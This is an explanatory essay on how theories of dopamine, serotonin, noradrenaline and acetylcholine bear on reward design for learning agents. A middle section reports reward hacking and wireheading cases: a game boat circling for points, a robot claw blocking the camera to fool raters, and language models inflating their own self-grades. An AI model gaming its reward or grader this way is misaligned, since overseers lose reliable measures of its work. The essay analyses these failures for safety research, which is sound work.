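# What theories of the brain's several neuromodulators suggest for reward design in artificial agents

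## What is a reward signal, and how can optimizing one go wrong?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to maximize the total of a number called the reward. The program, or agent, observes its situation, acts, receives a reward, and enters a new situation. Over many repetitions, it comes to favor the actions that led to more reward. A chess program can learn this way from a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. To train chatbots in a similar way, companies train a second model to predict which answers people prefer and use its score as the reward.

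Animals also learn from reward, but their brains do not seem to rely on a single number. Several chemicals, including dopamine and serotonin, spread widely through the brain and change how its cells respond and learn. This matters for reward design because artificial agents that learn from one number regularly find unintended ways to increase it. Would an agent with several signals be harder to corrupt, or harder to optimize past the point where its reward still tracks what the designer wanted?

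### Reward, value and the prediction error

A reward function is the rule that turns what happens into reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses a toy world in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. At each step, the reward is the number of diamonds in the goal area minus the number of rocks there. The designer writes that rule, but a separate learning process has to discover how to get behind a diamond and push it toward the goal area.

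Reward is immediate, whereas the value of a situation is the total future reward the agent can expect from it, with later rewards counting for less. The discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less. If it is 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 9 when it is one step away, 8.1 at two steps and about 3.5 at ten. *Meta-Learning*, a course chapter from the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology, gives the rule of thumb that a goal about n steps away needs a discount factor of about 1 − 1/n, so a hundred-step task calls for 0.99. A much lower setting makes the agent impulsive, and a setting very close to 1 makes it slow to learn its predictions.

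The agent does not know these values at the start. It could wait until a task ends, add up what it received and correct its estimates then, but it would have to remember every step along the way. A cheaper method compares estimates at successive moments. If the estimates are right, the value of the present situation equals the next reward plus the discounted value of wherever the agent lands. Any mismatch is the reward prediction error:

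prediction error = reward + (discount factor × value of next situation) − value of present situation

Suppose an agent in a maze stands at a junction whose value it estimates at 4. It steps into a corridor, collects a reward of 1 on the way, and estimates the corridor's value at 6. With a discount factor of 0.9, the error is 1 + 0.9 × 6 − 4 = 2.4, so the junction was better than the agent had estimated. The learning rate determines how much this error changes the estimate. At a rate of 0.1, the estimate rises by 0.24, to 4.24. If the same step kept giving the same result, the estimate would approach 6.4, where the error is zero and learning stops. A rate of 0.5 would raise the estimate to 5.2 after one step, but would also make it more sensitive to unusual outcomes. A learning rate of 0.1 roughly averages over the last ten outcomes.

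The agent can also use the same error to adjust its behavior. A positive error indicates that the action just taken went better than expected, so the agent can learn to take it more often.

### Dopamine neurons and the prediction error

Engineers developed this method without reference to dopamine. In *A framework for mesencephalic dopamine systems based on predictive Hebbian learning*, Montague, Dayan and Sejnowski (1996) then proposed that rises and falls in the activity of the midbrain's dopamine neurons represent errors in predicting reward. In *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997) compared the formula with recordings from single dopamine neurons in alert monkeys.

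In one task, a small light came on and a monkey had to touch a lever to get a drop of juice. Early in training, most dopamine neurons fired a short burst just after the juice. Several days later, they fired just after the light instead and did not respond to the juice, which the monkey now expected. When the monkey made a mistake and no juice came, firing fell below its resting rate at the moment the juice was due, more than a second after the light, with no signal in between to mark the time.

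All three results follow from the formula. If the juice counts as 1, there is no discounting and every value starts at 0, the first juice gives an error of 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, a burst. Once the monkey has learned the task, every moment between light and juice has a value of 1, so the juice gives 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. The light gives 0 + 1 − 0 = 1, because nothing predicted it and so the value just before it was still close to 0. If the juice doesn't arrive, the error is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1, the dip.

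The formula fits the recordings well, but not completely. Between 55 and 80 percent of the neurons showed these responses, and later work has found more variety among dopamine neurons than the 1997 account allowed for. The neurons also fired at novel sights and sounds for the first few presentations, which the formula by itself does not explain. When juice arrived half a second early, the neurons fired at the juice but did not dip at the usual time, although the simplest version of the formula predicts a dip there. And because these were only recordings, they showed that dopamine activity looks like a prediction error, but not that it drives learning.

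On this account, a dopamine burst is not reward. When a monkey drinks juice it fully expected, its dopamine neurons stay at their resting rate. It is much less clear what in the brain corresponds to the reward term. Schultz and colleagues assumed that a measure of reward reaches the dopamine neurons from elsewhere.

They also doubted that one number could be enough. The neurons responded alike to a piece of apple and a drop of juice, and hardly at all to a puff of air on the hand. An animal that receives only this broadcast error, without knowing which stimulus caused it, might learn to approach food when it is thirsty. They concluded that realistic environments require signals with several components, and suggested that other brain structures work out what kind of reward has arrived. The case for more than one signal is therefore about as old as the dopamine theory, but in 1997 it was about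 learning the right thing, and nobody was offering it as protection against an agent that games its reward.

### The four main neuromodulators

Dopamine is a neuromodulator, a chemical released widely in the brain that changes how neurons respond and learn, whereas an ordinary transmitter excites or inhibits its target. Most of the neurons that release dopamine are in two clusters in the midbrain. Serotonin reaches much of the forebrain from the dorsal raphe, a cluster in the brainstem. Experiments have linked it to waiting for delayed rewards, one of several competing roles proposed for it. Noradrenaline comes from another brainstem cluster, the locus coeruleus, and has a role in theories of when an animal should stick with a good option and when it should try something else. Acetylcholine comes from clusters at the base of the forebrain and in the brainstem, and appears to help animals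 learn from new sensory input.

In 2002 the neuroscientist Kenji Doya matched all four neuromodulators to parts of the learning method above. He proposed, in OIST's summary, that dopamine carries the prediction error, serotonin sets the discount factor, noradrenaline sets how random the choice of action is, and acetylcholine sets the learning rate. Rival theories dispute most of this, but the proposal shows that "several signals" need not mean several rewards. If Doya is right, the brain has one error signal and three other signals that control how the error is used. An engineer who copied that arrangement would build an agent quite different from one with four reward functions.

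### Reward hacking, wireheading and overoptimization

Writers on AI use terms for reward failures loosely. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists overoptimization and reward tampering among the near-synonyms of reward hacking. Distinguishing them is useful because a defense against one failure may not work against another.

Reward hacking means earning high measured reward by exploiting a flaw in the reward function. The standard example is a boat in the video game CoastRunners, one of 26 cases that Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected and checked in *AI Finds A Way*. The agent's designers wanted the boat to win races and used the game's score as the reward, but the game also gives points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there, catching fire and ramming other boats.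 It scored about 20 percent higher than human players without having to finish the race. The game counted the points correctly, but points were a poor measure of racing. Dharna and colleagues think the boat would probably not have learned to circle on a course without the lagoon, so a designer cannot judge a reward function without considering the environment the agent will act in.

Wireheading means obtaining reward by acting on the reward signal or its inputs. The term goes back to a 1954 experiment in which James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes into rats' brains and let the rats press a lever for a pulse of current, which they did compulsively. A language model can do the equivalent simply by grading its own work. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) trained small models to do a task and then grade themselves, with the grade serving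 as the reward. On summarization, one model's reward rose to about 0.95 while the measured quality of its summaries was near 0.05. With an outside grader, the same model reached about 0.20 on both.

Some of that gap has nothing to do with reward. When the experimenters asked for a self-grade but ignored it in training, the model still overrated its summaries by about 0.55, compared with 0.92 when the grade counted toward its reward. That was the only difference between the setups, so the extra inflation comes from the model's control over its reward.

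Africa and Ting also prove why we should expect an agent with such control to use it. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, honest work earns at most 0.8 per step, and some action that is always available sets the reward to 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, taking that action forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10. Taking one honest step and then returning to tampering is worth at most 0.8 + 9 = 9.8. The gap is always at least 1 minus the most that honest work can earn per step, whatever the discount factor, so making the agent more patient does not help. However, the proof concerns the best possible policy, and a real learner first has to come across the tampering action.

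*Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) describes a small experiment in which both failures are possible. The agent earns reward for relieving artificial needs, and picking up a key relieves one of them. Repeatedly dropping the key and picking it up again is reward hacking, because the agent really does pick up the key but achieves nothing useful. The agent can also press a button that sets all its needs to zero, which is wireheading because it changes the reward function's input. Everitt and colleagues distinguish this kind of tampering from rewriting the reward function itself, which an agent might do if it could edit the program that computes its score.

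The distinction is not always clear. In another case from Dharna and colleagues, people watched a robot claw on a screen and judged whether it had grasped an object. The claw learned to block the camera's view of the object, which looked like a successful grasp on the screen. Africa and Ting class this as reward hacking, but one could as easily say the claw interfered with the input to the reward.

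Overoptimization is about how hard the agent pursues an imperfect measure. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives the telltale sign: the measured score goes up while an independent assessment of the task goes down. A toy example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has numbers small enough to follow. A system can produce three answers:

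| Answer | How often it appears | True quality | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The reward correctly ranks A above B, the two common answers. Its only serious mistake is to overrate C, which rarely appears. Suppose the system draws several answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. With one draw, average quality is 0.74. With four, it rises to 0.84, because the system usually keeps A rather than B. With a hundred, C almost always appears and has the highest reward, so average quality falls to 0.47. Average reward rises throughout, from 0.55 to 0.61 to 0.64, so someone who watched only the reward would see steady improvement. Researchers have measured curves of this shape in language models.

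The decline is not inevitable. Wahi points out that a reward that overstates the quality of every answer by the same amount still ranks the answers correctly, so no amount of optimization will make it fail. Reward hacking can also happen without any decline. In one commercial system, a change to the instructions raised an automated judge's pass rate from 23.1 to 80.0 percent by adopting vocabulary that the judge rewarded, but the system's precision at finding defects did not change.

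### Why the remedies differ

In the toy example, the fix is to stop at four draws. Developers of language models do something similar when they subtract a penalty from the reward as the model strays from its starting behavior. The penalty helps when the mistakes lie far from that behavior. It helps much less with a model that grades itself, which only needs to write a higher number in one place. The obvious fix for reward hacking is a better reward function, but even a perfect description of the task would not have stopped the self-grading model, because the description never determined its reward. Africa and Ting conclude that preventing wireheading instead requires building the system so that the agent cannot reach the signal.

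Adding signals might help with any of these problems, but it might not. A second reward for progress along the course could have made the lagoon less attractive, if the designer had thought to include it. In the toy example, a second score would have lowered C's ranking if it rated C poorly, but not if it shared the first score's mistake. If the model gave itself a second grade, it could inflate that one too. A grade from outside would help because the model has no access to it, but a single signal can be protected in the same way.

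Having several neuromodulators does not by itself protect the brain from this kind of failure. Olds and Milner's rats had all four, and they still pressed the lever. Experiments can test whether the other three limit how far such behavior goes or how many animals develop it, as they may.

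## What do the main theories say each neuromodulator does?

Engineers mostly choose a reinforcement learning program's settings, such as its learning rate and discount factor, by trial and error, and settings that suit one task can fail on the next. Animals adapt readily to new surroundings without anyone to tune them. Doya (1999) concluded from this contrast, in *Metalearning, Neuromodulation and Emotion*, that the brain probably adjusts its own settings, and he proposed that neuromodulators do the adjusting. He set out the theory at length in 2002.

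### Doya's proposal

In Doya's scheme, dopamine carries the prediction error and each of the other three chemicals controls one number in the equations around it. Serotonin controls the discount factor, which multiplies the value of the next situation inside the error itself. Acetylcholine controls the learning rate, which comes in when the agent updates its estimate:

new value = old value + (learning rate × prediction error)

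Noradrenaline controls how random the agent's choices are. An agent that always took the action with the highest estimated value would never find out that one of its estimates was wrong, so many programs choose by a rule that favors better actions without excluding worse ones:

chance of an action = e^(inverse temperature × its value) ÷ the sum of the same term over all actions

Here e is a constant, about 2.72. The name "inverse temperature" comes from physics, where heat makes particles behave more randomly, so a high inverse temperature means little randomness.

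Suppose an animal can have 1 unit of food now or 3 units after five steps. With a discount factor of 0.7, the later food is worth 3 × 0.7⁵, or about 0.50, so the animal takes the food now. With a factor of 0.9, the later food is worth about 1.77, so the animal waits. Its preference changes at a factor of about 0.80. If serotonin raises the discount factor, as Doya proposed, more serotonin should make animals more patient. Experimenters have since tested this prediction, with mixed results.

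For noradrenaline, suppose two actions have values of 1 and 2. At an inverse temperature of 0.5, the agent picks the better one about 62 percent of the time, and at 3 it does so about 95 percent of the time. Multiplying both values by six would have the same effect as raising the inverse temperature from 0.5 to 3, because only the product of inverse temperature and value matters. The theory is therefore hard to test from choices alone. If a drug makes an animal choose more consistently, it may have reduced the randomness, or it may have made the animal want the food more.

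Each setting involves a trade-off:

| Setting | Chemical in Doya's theory | If it is too low | If it is too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount factor | Serotonin | The agent neglects later consequences | Predictions are slow to learn and unreliable |
| Inverse temperature | Noradrenaline | The agent keeps taking actions it knows are worse | The agent settles early and may miss something better |
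| Learning rate | Acetylcholine | Learning is slow | Estimates swing with every outcome |

Schweighofer and Doya (2003), in *Meta-learning in Reinforcement Learning*, give several reasons why an agent can put too much weight on the future. Discounting at 0.99 is equivalent to not discounting but facing a 1 percent chance of death at every step, so a factor very close to 1 suits only an agent with a very long life ahead of it. An animal also has to eat before it starves, and a robot has to recharge before its battery runs out. If the world is unpredictable, distant forecasts are of little use. OIST also describes an arithmetical problem. An agent that earns about 1 per step has values near 10 at a discount factor of 0.9 but near 1,000 at 0.999, and small differences between such large estimates outweigh the reward it has just received.

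The best settings also change as the agent learns. Engineers often write a schedule that reduces exploration and slows learning over time, but a schedule fails if the task changes halfway through. Schweighofer and Doya instead had the agent make small random changes to its own settings and move each one in whichever direction brought more reward. In simulations, this method found good settings in both stable and changing tasks. They suggested that dopamine could supply the necessary signal, with its brief bursts and slower background level as separate components. The method added five new settings, and they asked how those would be tuned.

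A good setting here is still one that brings more reward. If the reward is a poor measure of what the designer wanted, an agent that tunes itself this way should get better at optimizing for the wrong thing.

Of the four roles Doya assigned, dopamine's has held up best. The other three chemicals no longer match neatly to one setting each. *Acetylcholine modulates prefrontal outcome coding during threat learning under uncertainty* (Tu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments that link all four to the control of learning rate. Doya has also revised his account of serotonin. *Serotonergic modulation of cognitive computations* (Doya, Miyazaki and Miyazaki, 2021) proposes that serotonin signals the time and resources available, which would affect patience, exploration and learning rate together.

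### Noradrenaline and acetylcholine as signals of uncertainty

Yu and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty, Neuromodulation, and Attention*, consider how an animal works out whether a prediction failed because the world has changed or because it was unlucky. Someone who checks the weather forecast every morning knows that it is sometimes wrong, so one wet day after a dry forecast is no reason to stop checking. Yu and Dayan call this known unreliability expected uncertainty. If the forecast starts to fail much more often, perhaps because El Niño has begun, the old error rate no longer applies, and they call this unexpected uncertainty. They propose that acetylcholine signals expected uncertainty and noradrenaline signals unexpected uncertainty. Either signal should make the animal rely less on its predictions and more on its senses, and learn faster about its current situation.

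They drew on two lines of experiments. In the first, a cue shows where a target will probably appear, and subjects respond faster when the cue is right than when it is wrong. The size of that gap indicates how much they trust the cue. Nicotine, which mimics acetylcholine, narrowed the gap, and scopolamine, which blocks acetylcholine, widened it, with larger effects at higher doses. Changing noradrenaline levels made no consistent difference once subjects knew the task. In the second line, Devauges and Sara (1990) taught rats to find their way through a maze by location, then switched without warning to visual cues. Rats that received idazoxan, a drug that raises noradrenaline, learned to use the visual cues sooner than the others.

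To combine the two, Yu and Dayan modeled a game in which several colored arrows point left or right before a target appears. One color predicts the right side most of the time and the others point at random. Now and then, the experimenter changes which color matters. In the model, acetylcholine is the estimated chance that the trusted arrow is wrong on a given trial, and noradrenaline is the degree of doubt that it is the right arrow to trust. Both run from 0 to 1. After a miss, the model should give up on its current color if

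noradrenaline > acetylcholine ÷ (0.5 + acetylcholine)

The 0.5 is there because an arrow that no longer matters misses half the time. If the trusted arrow normally misses once in a hundred trials, the threshold is about 0.02, and a slight doubt is enough for the model to abandon it. If it normally misses 30 times in a hundred, the threshold is 0.375, and the model attributes most misses to chance. So the two chemicals reinforce each other in weakening trust in a cue, but they have opposite effects on the decision to drop it.

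On this account, whether extra noradrenaline helps depends on whether the environment has changed. Simulated rats with 10 percent extra learned the maze switch faster because they were right to doubt that the maze was still the same. In a maze that stayed the same, they would have been more likely to see changes that had not happened.

Later experiments support the noradrenaline half of the theory reasonably well. Lui, Brink and Corbit (2024), in *Optogenetic stimulation of the locus coeruleus enhances appetitive extinction in rats*, found that exciting the brain's main noradrenaline cluster helped rats learn that something no longer brought a reward (extinction). In *GluN2A Enables Noradrenergic Control of Prefrontal Oscillations and Cognitive Flexibility* (2026), exciting and inhibiting the noradrenaline neurons that reach the front of the brain both altered how well animals coped when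 the rewarded choice was reversed. The effect may be narrower than the theory implies, though. Brink, Lui and Corbit (2025), in *Alpha-2 agonism in the locus coeruleus impairs learning driven by negative prediction error*, suppressed the cluster with a drug and concluded that it matters for learning from rewards that fall short of expectation. But in one of their two tasks, in which two formerly rewarded cues appeared together without reward, the drug affected neither extinction nor whether the old behavior later returned.

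Marshall, Mathys and colleagues (2016) tested both halves of Yu and Dayan's proposal in people, using drugs that act on noradrenaline, acetylcholine and dopamine. Neuroscience News' *Three Brain Chemicals Affect How We Handle Uncertainty* reports that they linked noradrenaline to learning about unexpected changes, and acetylcholine to the balance between attributing events to chance and to a change in the situation. These results are close to the original proposal, although Dayan was one of the experimenters.

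In a newer experiment on acetylcholine, Tu and colleagues let mice run between two food sites by either of two paths. A puff of air hit them on 75 percent of runs along one path and 25 percent along the other. Normal mice learned to prefer the safer path. In a second group, the experimenters used light to boost acetylcholine in the prefrontal cortex during about half of the air puffs. These mice still often took the riskier path after five days. They would abandon the safer one after a single surprising puff, which we would expect if acetylcholine raises the learning rate, as Doya proposed. By Yu and Dayan's threshold, more acetylcholine should have made them disregard the puff.

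I wouldn't call this a refutation, because the light produced bursts lasting 0.3 seconds and the theory is about a level that shifts over many trials. Tu and colleagues also point out that too much acetylcholine can disrupt behavior as badly as too little. They had only six mice in one group and four in the other.

### Noradrenaline as a volume control

Noradrenaline neurons also fire in brief bursts at familiar stimuli in tasks an animal has mastered, when nothing about the situation has changed. Dayan and Yu, in *Norepinephrine and Neural Interrupts*, extended the uncertainty theory to cover these bursts. Aston-Jones and Cohen (2005), in *An Integrative Theory of Locus Coeruleus-Norepinephrine Function*, made the bursts central to a separate theory.

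The theory is based on recordings in monkeys, which show two patterns of activity. In the phasic mode, the neurons have a moderate background firing rate and add a burst when the monkey reaches a decision about something relevant to the task, and its responses are mostly accurate. In the tonic mode, background firing is high, the bursts disappear and the monkey is easily distracted. Monkeys are drowsy when firing is very low, so performance is best at a middle level.

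Aston-Jones and Cohen explain this through gain, which is how strongly a neuron responds to its input:

activation = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−gain × input))

At a gain of 1, an input of +1 gives an activation of 0.73 and an input of −1 gives 0.27. At a gain of 3, the same inputs give 0.95 and 0.05, which are much further apart. Doya's rule for choosing between two actions has exactly this form, with inverse temperature as the gain and the difference in value as the input. The theories differ over timing. In one theory, a burst of noradrenaline sharpens the response just when a decision has been made, which helps the animal exploit what it knows, while a constantly high level supports other behavior as well, and the animal starts to explore. On the plainest reading of Doya's theory, more noradrenaline should always mean less exploration.

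Two frontal areas that track benefits and drawbacks would control the switch. They would keep the neurons in the phasic mode while the task remains rewarding, and shift the neurons into the tonic mode when the reward declines for long enough. This would lead an animal to leave an exhausted food patch, but not obviously to leave a lever that delivers reward every time, because the reward never declines.

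*Dorsal anterior cingulate-brainstem ensemble as a reinforcement meta-learner* (Silvetti, Vassena and colleagues, 2018) presents a computer model, the Reinforcement Meta Learner, in which noradrenaline has another role. One part of the model chooses actions, and a second part chooses how much dopamine and noradrenaline to release. The noradrenaline module then sets the learning rate by estimating how quickly the environment is changing, and it also controls effort.

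Silvetti and colleagues ran their model as 12 simulated subjects, who made 432 choices between two options. In a third of the trials, one option paid off 70 percent of the time and the other 30 percent. In another third, both paid off 60 percent of the time, and in the rest the odds kept changing. A good learner should raise its learning rate only when the odds change, because surprises in the other two conditions are noise. The model did this, as people had in an earlier experiment. Their pupils, a rough indicator of noradrenaline activity, followed the same pattern. This supports the model, but the result was already known, and other models could probably reproduce it too.

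The model's treatment of dopamine is relevant to wireheading. Dopamine affects the size of the reward signal, so the part that controls its release has some influence over the agent's own reward, much as Africa and Ting's self-grading models did. A penalty for releasing the chemicals limits how much that part releases. Silvetti and colleagues wanted to explain how animals stay motivated when no reward is near, and they did not test whether the penalty would stop an agent that had learned to exploit its influence over its reward.

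Noradrenaline now seems to carry different signals to different places, which makes all of these theories harder to state. Su, Kosillo and colleagues (2026), in *Topographic structure and function of locus coeruleus noradrenaline neurons*, traced 132 of these neurons in mice and found that most reach mainly one part of the nervous system. They also recorded from others while mice chose between two spouts whose odds of giving water kept changing. Neurons that project to the cortex fired when mice switched spouts, which fits the theories about change and exploration. These neurons also carried reward prediction errors, which Doya had assigned to dopamine. Neurons lower in the locus coeruleus had higher background activity when mice ignored the signal to choose, which looks more like Aston-Jones and Cohen's tonic mode, so each theory may be right about some of the neurons.

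### Reporting reward, reporting error and setting how learning runs

For reward design, these disagreements matter less than whether a signal represents reward, represents an error, or controls how learning proceeds. Only a signal that represents reward adds a second reward.

If an agent earns 1 for every target it hits and nothing for finishing a race, no discount factor will give finishing any value. A higher learning rate helps the agent discover the targets sooner, and a lower inverse temperature makes it act more randomly, but neither makes it prefer the finish line. For the agent to aim for the finish line, something has to reward finishing.

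Extra error signals don't necessarily help either, because they may all be errors in predicting the same reward. Suppose one chemical carried only positive prediction errors and another only negative ones. The brain could then learn at different rates from good and bad surprises, but if the reward did not depend on crossing the finish line, neither signal would. If the second chemical instead carried errors in predicting pain, the agent would be learning to avoid pain as a separate quantity, and the two errors would come from two different rewards.

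Signals that set how learning runs can still affect overoptimization. In the earlier toy system, the reward correctly ranks A above B but overrates C, a rare and poor answer. Suppose the system weights each answer's usual frequency by e^(inverse temperature × reward), instead of drawing many answers and keeping the highest-reward one. At an inverse temperature of 0, average quality is 0.74. At 20 it rises to 0.86 because A becomes more common and B less so. At 300 it falls to 0.43 because C dominates. Changing this one setting moves the system from too little optimization to too much, without a second reward.

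Average reward keeps rising as the inverse temperature increases from 0 to 300, so a mechanism that tuned the inverse temperature by reward, as Schweighofer and Doya's method does, would go past the best point. To stop there, it would need some other information about quality, and the protection would then come from that information rather than from the tuning.

In the theories above, noradrenaline and acetylcholine mostly regulate how learning happens. Serotonin is harder to classify because it has a similar role in some theories but is linked to punishment in others.

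### Byrnes and the case for studying the reward function

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks that people who look to the brain for help with alignment should study its reward function. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, last revised in January 2026, he divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem and a Steering Subsystem. The Learning Subsystem includes the cortex, striatum and cerebellum, makes up more than 90 percent of the brain, and starts life with no useful knowledge. The Steering Subsystem is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, and the genome largely fixes what it does. It sends the Learning Subsystem rewards, errors and settings, so his account allows for all three kinds of signal.

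Byrnes puts most emphasis on what a learner is rewarded for. A human cortex and a squirrel cortex may run similar learning algorithms, but the human brainstem might reward high social status while the squirrel's rewards burying nuts. Similarly, changing one line of code so that a chess program gets +1 for losing instead of winning will make it superb at losing. Byrnes complains that textbooks and neuroscientists concentrate on how a learner uses reward and say little about what the reward should be.

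He does not expect artificial agents to acquire human motives just by becoming intelligent. Some highly competent people seem to lack the usual social instincts, which suggests to him that intelligence does not require them. Developers would have to work out how these instincts operate and build them in on purpose.

That is difficult partly because the Steering Subsystem has no direct access to what the rest of the brain has learned. Mice have a brainstem circuit that makes them run from an expanding dark shape overhead. The genome could not have wired that response to the visual cortex, because the cortical neurons that will come to represent a bird are not fixed in advance. Innate rewards therefore have to rely on fairly simple detectors or on some indirect route to learned concepts. Simple detectors can be fooled, just as the robot claw fooled people by blocking the camera's view.

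When a reader asked Byrnes why he covered dopamine but not serotonin, he replied that serotonin has different roles in different places, none of them particularly relevant to alignment. His answer follows fairly naturally from the rest of his argument if serotonin only adjusts patience or learning speed, but less well if it signals something bad that dopamine does not.

In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, a roadmap for using neuroscience to make AI safer, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) agree with Byrnes that the brain's reward function deserves much more study. They also argue more broadly for using the brain as a model, including how it handles several goals at once. Engineers usually combine goals by adding them up with fixed weights, and in practice one goal tends to dominate. A thirsty zebra, by contrast, can weigh its need for water against the danger of crocodiles in the waterhole.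 Mineault and colleagues also stress that many of the brain's rewards are homeostatic, so water stops being rewarding once the animal has had enough. An agent built that way would get less reward from each additional paperclip, which they think would make it less likely to turn the whole world into paperclips. They suggest that understanding the brain's reward functions might provide effective defenses against reward hacking.

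The evidence for that last step is thin. The zebra example shows that animals can balance goals, but not how. *Does the solution to building safe artificial intelligence lie in the brain?*, an essay in The Transmitter by one of the roadmap's authors, lists the mechanism among the things researchers still understand poorly. Some rewards also saturate poorly. Food stays rewarding after an animal has eaten enough, because the body can store fat, and according to the roadmap, some researchers blame this, together with cheap and very tasty food, for obesity. Homeostasis also would not have stopped Metoyer's agent from pressing the button that set its needs to zero.

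Mineault and colleagues also differ from Byrnes over where to look. He would trace the innate circuits directly. One of their proposals is to record prediction errors from the dopamine system and work backward to the reward, which means rearranging the prediction error formula:

reward = prediction error + value of present situation − (discount factor × value of next situation)

In the earlier maze example, the error was 2.4 and the two values were 4 and 6. Using the true discount factor of 0.9 gives the correct reward of 1, but a researcher who assumed a factor of 0.8 would get 1.6. So anyone who infers the reward function from errors and values also needs to know the discount factor, and if serotonin affects that factor, they must account for serotonin.

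## Is dopamine itself a single reward signal?

Mineault and colleagues propose working backward from dopamine to the reward, which assumes that there is one prediction error to record. In the original theory, all dopamine neurons broadcast roughly the same number, so it hardly matters which one a researcher picks. Recordings from single neurons now show that they differ in consistent ways. The neurons may track separate rewards, or they may predict the same reward in different ways, in which case they would all share that reward's flaws.

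### Optimistic and pessimistic neurons

An ordinary learner gives good and bad surprises the same weight, so its estimate settles at the average outcome. In distributional reinforcement learning, a method from AI research, many learners estimate the same reward but weight the surprises differently. Suppose a gamble pays 10 or nothing with equal chance, and three learners play it many times:

| Learner | Learning rate after a good surprise | Learning rate after a bad surprise | Estimate settles near |
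|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | 0.1 | 0.3 | 2.5 |
| Neutral | 0.2 | 0.2 | 5 |
| Optimistic | 0.3 | 0.1 | 7.5 |

When the optimistic learner's estimate is 7.5, a win produces a prediction error of +2.5 and a loss produces one of −7.5. The win raises the estimate by 0.3 × 2.5 = 0.75 and the loss lowers it by 0.1 × 7.5 = 0.75, so on average the estimate does not change.

Together, the three estimates describe the gamble better than the average does. If the payout were always 5, all three learners would settle at 5. With a 10 percent chance of 50, which also averages 5, they would settle at about 1.8, 5 and 12.5. The same payout can also be better than one learner predicted and worse than another predicted. If the first gamble unexpectedly paid 5, the payout would be above the pessimistic learner's estimate and below the optimistic learner's.

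Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2020), in *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning*, looked for this disagreement in earlier recordings from the ventral tegmental area, one of the midbrain's dopamine clusters. On each trial, a mouse received one of seven amounts of water, chosen at random, from 0.1 to 20 microliters. Across the six mice, 13 of 40 neurons fired above their resting rate when 5 microliters arrived, and 10 fired below it. The amount at which a neuron switched from dips to bursts in one half of the trials predicted its switching point in the other half, so the differences were not just noise. Neurons that responded more steeply to good surprises than to bad ones also switched at larger amounts, as in the table.

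In a second task, with five other mice, three odors signaled a 10, 50 or 90 percent chance of water. The standard theory predicts that every neuron's response to the 50 percent odor will fall at the same point between its responses to the other two. Instead, 10 of 31 neurons responded to it almost as they did to the 90 percent odor, and the responses of 9 others were closer to their responses to the 10 percent odor. By chance, about three neurons should have stood out in either direction. Dabney and colleagues could also reconstruct the approximate range of water amounts from the neurons' activity.

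None of this shows that mice use the extra information when they choose. Dabney and colleagues suggested activating only the optimistic neurons to see whether an animal's expectations change, which would be a much stronger test. Beyond dopamine, *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* reports similar optimistic and pessimistic neurons in the anterior cingulate cortex of primates, and differences in how fast these neurons learned from good and bad surprises.

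### Short and long time horizons

Dopamine neurons also differ in how steeply they discount delayed rewards. Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, recorded these neurons in mice performing two tasks. According to Harvard's molecular and cellular biology department, some neurons mainly reflected immediate outcomes, while others tracked rewards over much longer periods. In a workshop version of the work, Masset (2023) reported that neurons with a long time horizon in one task tended to have one in the other, so the discount factor seems to be a property of the individual neuron.

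An agent that uses several discount factors can distinguish situations that look the same under a single one. A learner with a factor of 0.9 values a reward of 10 after five steps at 5.9, the same as an immediate reward of 5.9. A second learner with a factor of 0.5 values the delayed reward at 0.3 and the immediate one at 5.9. The agent can use both learners' values to tell a large, distant reward from a small, immediate one.

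An agent that averages over such learners behaves differently from one with a single intermediate discount factor. Suppose it averages values computed with discount factors of 0.5 and 0.95. It will take 6 units now over 10 units in two steps, because the later reward is worth only 5.8. If both rewards are delayed by ten more steps, they are worth 1.8 and 2.7, and the agent prefers to wait. With one discount factor, the same delay would never change its preference. *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations* (Kurth-Nelson and Redish, 2009) proposed this averaging as an explanation for hyperbolic discounting, in which value falls quickly over the first few steps of delay and more slowly after that.

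The horizons also vary across the striatum, a deep brain region where dopamine affects how animals learn and choose actions. In rats, *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons* found long horizons in the lower part of the striatum and progressively shorter ones toward its upper, outer part. This variation complicates Doya's theory, in which serotonin sets the discount factor. If each neuron has its own discount factor, serotonin would have to shift them all or change how much each one counts.

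### Errors about features, and errors without value

Ben Engelhard recorded dopamine neurons in mice as they ran through a virtual maze and decided which way to turn. Before the reward, different neurons responded to different things, such as the animal's position or what it could see. When the reward came, they responded much more alike. Neither of the findings above explains this pattern. The Transmitter reports that Engelhard took the data to Nathaniel Daw, a theorist at Princeton, who first advised him to fit the data to the standard model.

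In 2024, Daw, Engelhard and their colleagues published a different explanation. An animal in a complicated environment can estimate value by adding up contributions from many features, and each dopamine neuron may report the error for one feature. Take the earlier maze example, in which the value rose from 4 to 6, the reward was 1, the discount factor was 0.9 and the error was 2.4. Suppose position contributed 3 to the value both before and after the step, while a visual cue's contribution rose from 1 to 3. If each feature gets half the reward, the errors are:

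position: 0.5 + 0.9 × 3 − 3 = 0.2

visual cue: 0.5 + 0.9 × 3 − 1 = 2.2

The neurons' shares of the error add up to 2.4, the same as the original error. Dividing the error this way lets the animal learn more about the cue, whose contribution was further off. It also explains why the neurons respond similarly when the reward arrives, since each receives a share of the same reward.

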